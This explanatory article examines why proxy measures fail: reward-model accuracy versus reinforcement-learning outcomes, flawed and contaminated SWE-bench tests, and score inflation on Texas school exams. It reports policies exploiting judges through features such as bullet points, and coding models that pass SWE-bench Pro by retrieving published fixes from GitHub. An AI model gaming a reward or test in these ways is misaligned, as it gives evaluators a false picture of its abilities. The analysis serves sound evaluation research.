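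The best-of-16 answers came from the same Tulu model that the training runs started from. The Llama-based reward models could therefore judge the starting policy's answers well, at least on those tasks. A natural explanation is distribution shift, where training used prompts, or led the policy to produce answers, on which these reward models were less reliable. The reward models trained on other prompts fit this explanation, because they also did worse than their benchmark scores suggested. But their best-of-16 results were already mediocre, so some of their weakness existed before the policy was trained.

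In a test with 977 prompts, each answered by eight models, reward models ranked answers from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models did. Their errors therefore depend partly on which model wrote the answer. A benchmark that mixes answers from 20 models averages over this effect, whereas during training every answer comes from one policy, which keeps changing.

The evidence is still indirect. Malik and colleagues found the same gap with a weaker KL penalty, so it wasn't specific to one setting. But the mismatch could affect training by changing the size of the scores rather than by causing wrong rankings. Measuring each reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers throughout training would separate these explanations.

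### Two judges and one policy

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison because its two judges are almost equally accurate. Both are generative reward models, which write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Qwen3-14B is a general-purpose model, and RRM-32B is a larger model specialized for judging. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose the better answer.

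| Set of comparisons | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 |
| RewardBench 2, converted to pairs | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2 | 65.1 |

Each judge then supervised the training of the same policy, Qwen3-8B, under identical settings. The policy received +1 when the judge ranked its answer above a reference answer written by another model, and −1 otherwise. It also received −1 if its answer was more than 40% to 60% longer than the reference, with the exact limit depending on length. Simple padding is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

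The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy's average on eight outside benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 59.1, mostly through better results on conversation and instruction tasks. With RRM-32B, the outside average collapsed, which Lai and colleagues show as a curve without a final figure. The second run is a clear case of overoptimization that the accuracy figures would not have predicted.

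Lai and colleagues looked for the difference in the judges' written reasons. In their illustration, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and a judge compares a sympathetic answer that happens to contain a bulleted list with a clinical one. A judge that chooses the sympathetic answer because of its bullet points is scored as correct, but a policy trained on its verdicts can earn rewards by adding bullet points to any answer, which is an example of causal Goodhart.

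They call a correct verdict with the wrong reasons *spuriously correct*. To measure how common these verdicts are, they had the AI model Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's reasons with a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts were spurious, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. The rates were 36.7% and 20.1% on RewardBench 2, and 62.4% and 36.9% on PPE-Preference.

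Across the tested judges, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained policy's results, depending on the set of comparisons. The share of verdicts that were both correct and correctly explained had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. These figures rest on very few judges, and RRM-32B strongly influences them. Among the six other judges with published final results, the correlations are roughly 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Accuracy therefore had some predictive value, but it didn't identify the one judge whose policy collapsed, which is the case a developer would most want to catch.

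The case for spurious correctness as the explanation also has weaknesses. Further training of Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone raised its spurious rate on HelpSteer3 from 40.0% to 46.9%, yet the policy trained with it scored slightly higher, 59.4 instead of 59.1. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations. A judge's written reasons may not be what determined its verdict. Human reviewers largely agreed with Gemini's assessments, but they checked only 53 examples.

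### Errors that matter and errors that don't

Accuracy gives every wrong ranking the same weight, although their effects on training can differ enormously. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyzed these effects in a simplified model of reinforcement learning with one prompt and exact calculations in place of samples. In the simplest version, the pull of training on an answer y is

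π(y) × (r(y) − r̄),

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) is its proxy reward and r̄ is the policy's current average reward. A positive pull raises the raw score that determines the answer's probability, and a negative pull lowers it.

Two kinds of error are mostly harmless in this model. If a bad answer's reward is too high but still below the policy's average, the pull remains negative. If the policy almost never produces the answer, the pull is tiny whatever the reward. However, the guarantee for rare answers covers only a fixed amount of training, and the rarity it requires grows exponentially with that amount. An error like Grader B's can therefore be harmless early in training and disastrous later.

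Some reward model errors help training. Suppose the best possible answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.1, and every other answer has a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.82. The pull on an answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.162 for the mediocre answer and 0.001 × 1.82 = 0.0018 for the best one. Training on the true reward therefore moves the policy toward the mediocre answer, where it can stall for a very long time. If a proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1, the policy avoids this stall and reaches the best answer sooner.

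The same mechanism can make partial credit harmful. Shang and colleagues trained a small model to satisfy two constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success could lead it to learn both.

They used this analysis to derive *harm-aware accuracy*, which does not count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected answer still scores below the policy's average for that prompt. They tested it by training four small policies with each of 13 reward models and measuring the gain with a separate gold model. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy. But its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so excluding harmless errors solves only a small part of the problem.

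### How far apart the scores are

Accuracy also doesn't depend on the distance between scores. A reward model that gives three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 has the same accuracy as one that gives them 0, 0.5 and 1, but the first provides a much weaker training signal. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure the spread of scores with *reward variance*, half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn from the policy. Multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold, so they normalize the scores before comparing reward models.

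They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten. The result applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. In a simpler setting, where every answer has its own adjustable parameter, they also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily more slowly than a very inaccurate one. In some of their experiments, which used models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy with higher variance gave better results than training on the true reward.

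Reward variance depends on the policy. A reward model may separate fluent answers from gibberish clearly but give nearly equal scores to all fluent answers. It would then work well for training a poor policy but would improve an already fluent one slowly.

This helps explain why the same benchmark predicts best-of-16 much better than reinforcement learning. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so shrinking the gaps between them doesn't change which response it picks, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of those gaps. Low variance might account for part of the disappointing results with the Llama-based reward models, but it can't explain the collapse under RRM-32B, because the policy's reward rose throughout that run.

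Slow learning caused by low reward variance is also easy to mistake for an invalid proxy, since the gold score stays nearly flat in both cases. The difference usually shows in the proxy score, which barely moves when variance is low but climbs when an invalid proxy has plenty of variance.

### Rare and extreme errors

Accuracy is also a poor measure of rare, extreme errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that selecting strongly on a proxy can backfire when its error has a thicker tail than the target. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and a light tail if it falls faster.

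*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves two results that assume quality and error are independent. If both have light tails and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises expected quality without limit. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings expected quality back to that of an ordinary answer.

For example, suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1. Then one answer in 1,000 has an error above 10, but only about one in 3.5 million has a quality above 5. Nearly every answer that scores above 10 therefore has ordinary quality and a huge error. Normal noise like Grader A's doesn't have this effect, because huge errors are too rare.

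Independence is a strong assumption, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* acknowledges that real reward models seem to violate it. If errors are independent of quality, a better answer is at least as likely to pass any cutoff as a worse one, so the selected answers can't be worse on average than unselected ones. Grader B could therefore fall below its starting point only because its errors were not independent of quality.

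When errors depend on quality, light tails no longer guarantee that stricter selection keeps improving quality, and making a grader more accurate can make its selections worse. Suppose a grader adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the true quality of every answer. It ranks about 65% of pairs correctly. Removing the noise for all answers with a quality above 1 or below −1 raises its accuracy to about 70%. But noise can now raise the scores of only the answers in between, so the average quality of answers that score above 3 falls from 0.81 to about 0.34. As the cutoff rises further, average quality grows without limit under the original grader but approaches 1 under the more accurate one.

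Measurements of real reward models are mildly reassuring. *Catastrophic Goodhart* examined the scores that Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, gave to 16,000 texts written by a Llama model, and they looked roughly normally distributed. A search for high-scoring strings also found nothing worth exploiting, since producing the best string 1% of the time would have taken about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. But these tests measured the tail of the score, which is only indirect evidence about the tail of the error, and 16,000 samples would probably miss an error that occurs once in a million answers.

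Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, are much more pessimistic. They argue that nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can measure the tail of the error or locate the breaking point in advance. They consider a harmful reversal a plausible default and call for a limit on optimization. They are right that the error can't be measured against the true goal, although gold labels can locate a breaking point relative to the gold standard. Their inference from an unknown tail to a likely reversal is weaker, because not knowing whether the errors have light tails justifies caution without being evidence that the tails are heavy.

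### When a proxy has to fail

Philosophers have asked whether leaving something out is enough to make a proxy fail. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which the state of the world consists of several features, such as happiness and beauty. More of any feature is better, but each uses limited resources. The proxy ignores at least one feature, and maximizing the proxy drives every ignored feature to its lowest possible value, because any resources spent on that feature could raise the proxy instead.

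Optimizing a proxy that omits something valuable can make the world better or worse, depending on where it starts. In Neth's example, total value is happiness x plus beauty y, the resources allow any combination with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither feature can go below zero. Maximizing a proxy that counts only happiness leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. If the world starts with 3 of each, total value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts with 2 of each, total value rises from 4 to 4.25.

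Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition called compactness, which requires that the feasible states above any given level of value form a closed and bounded set. Neth objects that this condition guarantees harm only if the features the proxy ignores can fall far enough. The condition also excludes any measure of value that has a lowest possible level, even though proxies can fail under such measures.

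Neth offers two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best feasible state has more than the minimum of some feature the proxy ignores. Maximizing the proxy then never gives the best result, though it may still be an improvement. *Actual Balance* holds if some ignored feature is currently above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current state. Fully optimizing the proxy must then eventually leave things worse than at the start.

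Actual Balance seems plausible for many reward models. For example, if a reward model ignores factual accuracy and the policy's answers are now mostly accurate, answers with no accuracy would probably be worse, however well they read. But the theorem describes only the end point of optimization and does not estimate when the decline begins. A proxy can still be what Neth calls locally valid, meaning that raising it near the starting point also raises true value. The model also assumes that every feature competes for resources. Early training can often improve style and accuracy together, so the trade-off may appear only after those gains run out.

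### What a held-out check can rule out

Held-out accuracy is most useful for rejecting a reward model. If accuracy is near chance on answers like the policy's own, the model's ranking contains almost no information about their quality, so using it for selection or training is unlikely to help. In theory, training with a very inaccurate reward model can still produce a good policy, but only if the errors happen to fall on answers where they do little harm, and a developer would have no reason to expect that.

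High accuracy cannot show that a reward model will stay reliable under optimization pressure, and guaranteeing this takes many checks even in a simple case. Suppose a reward model makes no errors on 1,865 randomly drawn answers. At 95% confidence, it could still misjudge as many as one answer in 620. At that rate, if each such error gets the top score, as with Grader B, best-of-1,000 would pick a bad answer about 80% of the time. Keeping that risk below 5% would take almost 60,000 checks without an error, and the number of checks needed grows in proportion to the number of draws.

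Even that many checks on the starting policy's answers wouldn't be enough for training, because the policy's answers change as it trains. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use the training recipe of a benchmark's top reward model to build a new one suited to their own policy and prompts, rather than simply downloading the top model.

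## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: broken tests or leaked answers

Benchmarks can fail in the same two ways as reward models. SWE-bench, a widely used test of programming ability, failed in both ways at once, and each failure made the other harder to measure.

Each SWE-bench task comes from a real problem in an open-source software project. A user reported the problem on the code-sharing site GitHub, in a post called an issue, and a developer later fixed it with a code change called a patch. An AI system receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and writes its own patch. The benchmark runs two sets of tests that the system never sees. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, so they catch patches that break something else. A patch has to pass every test to count as a solution.

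SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro use the share of tasks solved as a proxy for the ability to fix software. Each task's tests come from the original fix, whose developer mostly wanted to confirm that this one fix worked. A correct patch that works differently can therefore fail, and a bad patch can pass if the developer had no reason to guard against it. These are faults of initial validity, since they would affect even a programmer who had never heard of SWE-bench. Contamination is a separate problem in which a benchmark's questions or answers are in a model's training data, which can raise the model's score without making it a better programmer.

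OpenAI tried to remove the bad tests by having three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. It published the remaining 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why this review wasn't enough.

### An audit of the tasks a model failed

Progress on Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, so it selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every issue they flagged.

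The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow because they required a particular way of writing the fix. In 18.8%, they were too wide because they checked for behavior not described in the issue. The other 5.1% had assorted faults. The 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If the reviewers were right, that is a minimum, because they did not examine the other 362 tasks.

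One of the narrow tests concerns pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of a program's structure. Python programmers can label a value with its type, for example to record that `a` is a piece of text, but the diagrams left these labels out. The issue was a request for a diagram that shows something like `a : String`. The developer's fix added a helper function named `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, and the tests begin by importing that function. If an engineer gives the helper another name or manages without one, the import fails and the tests stop before checking anything, even if the diagram is correct.

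A task from a mathematics library shows the other fault. The task description covers only one problem, a function that misses the root zero in certain equations. The original developer fixed two other problems in the same patch, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

Such flaws matter more as models improve. When the best model solved a third of the tasks, 82 unfair ones had little influence on the ranking. A model that solves 80.9% leaves only about 95 tasks unsolved, so unfair tests could account for much of the difference between leading models.

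### Why other audits found fewer flaws

Earlier estimates were lower. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research organization Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading submissions had solved. They judged 14 invalid and estimated the whole benchmark's error rate at 5% to 10%. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked software maintainers about 31 AI-written patches that had failed the tests. The patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue.

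A more recent audit, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), covers all 500 tasks. It had two AI models compare each task's tests with its description, and counted a task as flawed only if both models concluded that some reasonable, correct patch would fail.

| Tasks examined | Number | Share judged flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that none of five leading submissions solved | 40 | 35% |
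| Tasks that o3 did not solve consistently | 138 | 59.4% |
| Issues behind 31 patches that failed the tests | 27 | 3.7% |
| The whole benchmark, judged by two AI models | 500 | 23% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. A model can fail because a task is hard or because its tests are unfair, so unfair tests are more common among failed tasks than in the benchmark as a whole. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of the submissions solved. Brand and Denain scaled their 35% down by assuming that the tasks most submissions solved were sound. The same assumption reduces OpenAI's 59.4% to 16%, so the two estimates are closer than they first appear.

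The other audits checked whether the tests could reject a correct patch, while METR's check had maintainers judge particular patches. This can reveal an unfair test only if an AI system happened to write a patch that was otherwise good enough to accept. METR also didn't choose the patches at random. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0.1% and 19%.

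Aggarwal and Hu checked the AI judges in two ways. First, on tasks that earlier evidence had clearly classified as fair or unfair, the judges flagged 89% of the unfair ones and 4% of the fair ones. Second, Aggarwal and Hu had one of the models loosen the unfair requirements, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only because of the tests for the new behavior, and 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches passed. The 32-point difference supports the judges, although its 95% interval runs from 14 to 50 points, and a patch that passes a loosened test may still be wrong.

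Expert audits can find an unfair test before any model has trained on the benchmark. But an audit that starts from failures will rarely find tests that are too lenient, because those tests let wrong solutions pass. Reading a test also can't show whether a model has already seen the answer.

### Answers in the training data

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter by name and correctly placed its introduction at around Django 4.1.

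OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three other models on every task in Verified, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 had the answers and could change its approach as it went, and for the strongest cases another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix, or details of the task description, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID.

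One of the weaker published examples is Claude Opus 4.5 quoting a code comment word for word. The comment was in the code until the fix deleted it, so the model could have learned it from an old copy of the project. OpenAI also gave examples but did not report how common leakage was. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures this for a different group of models. Human experts revealed each issue piece by piece and checked the model's replies for details they had not yet given it. Every model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled parts of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%.

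Leaked answers and unfair tests make each other worse. A leak adds little on a fair test, which a capable model can pass anyway, but on an unfair test it supplies a detail the model could not work out through skill alone. Suppose that 16% of tasks have tests that only a leaked detail can satisfy. Model X solves 95% of the fair tasks and has memorized nothing, so it scores 0.84 × 95% ≈ 80%. Model Y solves 90% of the fair tasks and has memorized the necessary details for half of the unfair ones, so it scores 0.84 × 90% + 0.16 × 50% ≈ 84% and ranks first despite being worse at programming. Repairing the unfair tests would probably put X ahead again, even if Y's training data stayed just as contaminated, so this is an unusual case in which fixing one failure also reduces the other.

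### Detecting contamination

It is easier to show that a model remembers a fix than that the memory raised its score, but even apparent memory can mislead. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models gave correct file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench, but also up to 53% for files outside it. Much of what looked like memory of the benchmark was therefore something more general, such as good guessing. *Cross-Context Verification* proposes asking for the same solution in several separate sessions, on the theory that only reasoned answers would vary. However, a bug with one obvious fix would also produce identical answers.

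*BenchChecker* (2026) describes a check for whether a model was exposed to a fix during training. It tests whether the project was in the model's training data, then whether the fix was still in the project's code at the training data cutoff. Corrected code often stays in a project for years, so a model can learn a fix without encountering the benchmark. But exposure doesn't establish that the model remembered the fix or needed it.

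Chen and colleagues measured the effect on scores by disguising the projects. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, and reordered and partly rewrote the code without changing its behavior. Scores on Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models, and renaming usually lowered them the most. To check whether the disguise had just made the tasks harder, they also tried it on 110 issues that were newer than one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 17.27% on them with and without the disguise.

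The control is a good idea, but 17.27% of the 110 newer issues is only 19 solved tasks. On Verified, GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 46.8% to 35.6% with the disguise, a loss of about a quarter of its solved tasks. The same proportional loss on the newer issues would be four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The drop on Verified also reflects both memory of particular fixes and general familiarity with the projects, and a company that uses Django would count that familiarity as a real skill.

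Developers can also remove tasks that a model may have memorized and recalculate the score. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 4.7's improvement over its predecessor held with such tasks excluded, but objects that Anthropic didn't identify the excluded tasks. This check supports a comparison between two models better than it supports the score itself, and it depends on finding most of the memorized tasks.

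### Whether an accidental leak is optimization pressure

When fixes leak into training data by accident, the score becomes less valid because of a distribution shift. The benchmark works as intended for programmers who haven't seen the fixes, and later models have seen many of them. The leak doesn't count as optimization pressure by itself, because developers train on public code to make models better at programming, and that code includes the fixes whether or not anyone has looked at the benchmark.

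Even when answers leak into training data by accident, selection can favor keeping them. A developer who tries several sets of training data and keeps the one with the best SWE-bench score will tend to choose the one with the most answers. A model that searches the web for the published fix during the test is a clearer case of optimization pressure, particularly if training has rewarded it for passing tests by any available means.

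Accidental leakage and selection predict somewhat different results. An accidental leak should help on issues fixed before the model's training data was collected, whether or not the developer cares about SWE-bench. Selection should produce larger gains on SWE-bench than on equally old tasks whose scores nobody reports. Chen and colleagues compared older issues with newer ones, which can't separate the two explanations because both predict a difference. New tasks would remove the existing leaks, but continued selection could make scores on those tasks unreliable too.

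### What maintainers would accept

METR's main study, published in March 2026, looked for bad patches that pass the tests, an error that audits of failures miss. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for three of the projects in Verified. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and most of them had passed the tests. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so that 100% means as acceptable as the original human fixes.

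On this scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 points below the test score. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others for breaking other code or not solving the issue. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, so the gap doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable patches.

The size of the gap also depends on METR's assumption that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, which the audits of unfair tests make doubtful. METR's own correction, based on the one issue in 27, changed the gap little. But such a small sample is consistent with a rate as high as 19%, and if maintainers would accept that share of the failed patches, the gap would shrink by about half.

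Results for the oldest model in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, suggest that the tests were always a weak measure of whether a patch was fit to accept. The model came out in mid-2024, before Verified existed, so its developers couldn't have tuned it to that selection of tasks, although the original SWE-bench had been public since 2023. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take humans 4 minutes when success meant passing the tests, but only 2 minutes when it meant acceptance by the maintainers. The tests may be a better measure of the narrower question of whether the code works, since nobody designed them to judge style.

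A gap that widened over time would suggest optimization pressure, because models would be improving faster at passing tests than at writing acceptable patches. METR estimated that the gap grew by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error was 5.5, which gives a 95% interval from about −1 to 20. Among models that were the best available at release, the estimated growth was only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

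Even if the widening were well established, it could reflect rising scores, because a gap measured in points tends to grow with them. The oldest model passed the tests on about 32% of the 95 issues and the newest on about 66%. The average gap of 24.2 points is about 43% of the average test score. If maintainers had rejected that share of every model's passing patches, the gap would have grown from about 14 points to 29 in some 15 months, or roughly 12 points a year. That is slightly more than METR measured, so the estimated widening is not evidence that passing the tests became a weaker indicator of whether maintainers would accept a patch. The share of passing patches that maintainers accept would be a better measure to track over time.

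### A replacement with its own faults

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced 1,865 longer problems from 41 actively maintained projects, and 731 of them are public. Each task adds written requirements to the issue, which should make unfair tests less common. Contamination also looked milder, since none of the models OpenAI questioned could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

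*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a blog post published the next day, audited 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common problem it found was that tests were too lenient, as one would expect from a sample that wasn't selected from failures. Some tests barely checked the feature in question, and others were wrong. In one task, the tests fail any program that correctly reports that 3 is not among the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4.

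The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a new audit. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated them and a researcher made the final decisions, classing 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers also reviewed the 286 tasks, with five engineers per task, and classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and stopped recommending it.

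If broken tasks were impossible to pass, no model could score much above 70%. A model that scored 80.3% passed 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks were sound by the agents' count and 482 by the engineers'. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count or 105 by the second, and more if it failed any sound ones.

Such a score doesn't prove that the model had seen the answers, because a broken task can be too easy. The agents found tests that checked too little in 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks), and the engineers found them in 9.4% (about 69). Even if the model passed all of these, at least 26 of its passes by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers', came from tasks with other faults. These minimums are rough because the engineers often gave a task several labels. Guessing may account for some of the remaining passes, because an unstated requirement is sometimes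 the choice that most programmers would make anyway. On Verified, the top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged as unfair, so models can often pass unfair tests, with or without a leak.

Models also pass some tasks by copying the published fix. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report that a frontier model copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. After they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, so it had copied answers it could have produced without GitHub. The remaining successes, about a third, depended on looking up the answer.

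### Repairing the tasks and blocking the copying

Later audits agree that SWE-bench Pro had serious faults, though they measure different things. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 35% of the public tasks as unfair. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) applied a broader quality test, which only 461 of the 731 tasks passed. The data company Datacurve examined 30 random tasks and had an AI judge assess each patch. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the official tests rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. Datacurve makes a competing benchmark, so it had an interest in the result.

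Dan and colleagues tried to fix both failures. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. That share isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because more than half of the repairs were to the grading software or its environment. Where a task's description was incomplete, they corrected it and left the hidden tests unchanged. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its fix then had to pass the tests by following the new description.

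In one of these tasks, a program lists the applications on a computer. The hidden test required the name "Sample", but following the instructions produced "Sample.app", and every system failed. After the engineers added an instruction to drop the ending, all five systems in a later comparison solved the task. Of 27 tasks with repaired descriptions, 18 had gone unsolved in the earlier runs, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of those. Some of these systems are newer, which may explain part of the improvement. Still, correcting a description without changing the test shows directly whether missing information caused the failures.

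To prevent copying, Dan and colleagues cut off internet access, removed the fixes from the projects' stored histories and graded each patch on a clean copy of the project. Under these conditions, the best system, Claude Opus 5 running in the programming tool Claude Code, solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. Unfair tests and faulty grading had evidently caused many of the earlier failures, although copying had inflated other results.

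The 99.4% could still include remembered answers, because the public fixes are older than the models and blocking internet access doesn't remove them from a model's memory. Aggarwal and Hu suggest an experiment that would help distinguish remembered answers from inferred ones. The tests of an unfair task require details that the issue doesn't contain. Researchers could give models the issue, with and without the project's code, ask them to supply those details, and compare models with different release dates. A model that needs the code is probably inferring the details, while one that gets an arbitrary name right without the code has probably seen it before.

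## Fresh copies of an old test: school exams, ImageNet and GSM8K

Chen and colleagues disguised old programming tasks to separate memory from skill. A more direct way is to write a new test of the same skill and give it to the same students or AI models. Education researchers call this an audit test, and it works only if the subjects had no chance or no reason to prepare for it. If scores fall only for subjects who prepared for the old test, their preparation probably inflated their old scores. An equal drop for everyone probably means the new test is harder or covers different material.

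### A comparison of differences

In this invented example, Model X's developers finished it before the old test came out, and Model Y's developers finished theirs afterward.

| | Old test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70% | 66% | 4 points |
| Model Y | 85% | 73% | 12 points |

Model X can't have prepared for the old test, so its 4-point drop is an estimate of how much harder the new test is. Subtracting those 4 points from Y's 12-point drop leaves 8 points, an estimate of how much preparation inflated Y's old score. Y is still the better model, but it leads by 7 points instead of 15.

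In symbols, let h be the extra difficulty of the new test in points, and let e be the inflation in a model's old score. Each model's drop is h + e, so the difference between the drops is

(h + e_Y) − (h + e_X) = e_Y − e_X.

This equals Y's inflation only if X's inflation is zero and h is the same for both models. We can't tell from the four scores whether either condition holds. Suppose X had also prepared, raising its old score to 78%. Both models would then drop by 12 points, and the new test would just look harder. Or suppose neither model prepared, but the new test has more geometry, which Y is bad at. The scores could then match the table with no inflation.

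An audit test is also a poor check of initial validity. If the old test never measured the skill properly, a faithful copy will have the same fault, and scores on the two will match. For example, a copy of SWE-bench Verified made by the original method would have its own unfair tests. An independently designed test can expose such faults, but a gap in scores may only mean that the two tests measure different things.

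### The "Texas miracle"

Education researchers developed the method because of exams with serious consequences. In the 1990s, students in Texas had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to graduate from high school, and the results affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the gains with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test given to samples of students, with no consequences for them.

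Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth graders in Texas gained 0.31 standard deviations in reading on the TAAS but only 0.13 on NAEP. Black and Hispanic students gained even more on the TAAS, up to 0.49, but students of color gained only 0.15 on NAEP. White students in Texas improved by only 0.08 more on NAEP than white students nationally, and students of color improved no more than their counterparts elsewhere. In fourth-grade mathematics, however, NAEP gains ranged from 0.25 to 0.43 and clearly exceeded the national ones. Some of the improvement in Texas was therefore real, although the TAAS gains in mathematics were much larger still.

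Klein and colleagues considered narrow test preparation a plausible cause. Texas published the TAAS questions after each exam, and the next year's questions closely resembled them in format and content. Teachers could therefore drill students on particular types of question without seeing the next exam.

This reading depends on the TAAS and NAEP measuring the same general skills, and Klein and colleagues did not compare the content of the two tests in detail. NAEP follows a national panel's view of what students should know, while the TAAS followed the Texas curriculum, so part of the gap could have come from schools teaching the state curriculum better. Students may also try less hard on NAEP because it doesn't count. Klein and colleagues assume that this effect stayed constant, in which case it would lower NAEP scores every year without affecting the gains. In mathematics, the NAEP gains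 also covered 1992 to 1996 instead of 1994 to 1998.

A smaller study by the same team avoided some of these problems by giving other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders a few weeks after they took the TAAS. Students who did well on the TAAS mathematics test also tended to do well on a separate mathematics test, with a correlation of 0.46. But when the team compared the averages of the 20 schools, the correlation was only 0.02, even though the team's three tests correlated with one another at 0.71 to 0.88. Differences in coaching between schools could produce this pattern, since coaching a whole school raises its average without much changing which of its students do best. Twenty schools from one part of Texas are too few to establish this, and Klein and colleagues declined to draw conclusions.

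Other states had a similar problem to Texas. Education Week (2008) reported that Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test between 1992 and 1994 but slipped slightly on NAEP, and that the testing researcher Daniel Koretz called the state gains "bogus". *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* describes considerable score inflation in several states, including some with quite different testing systems.

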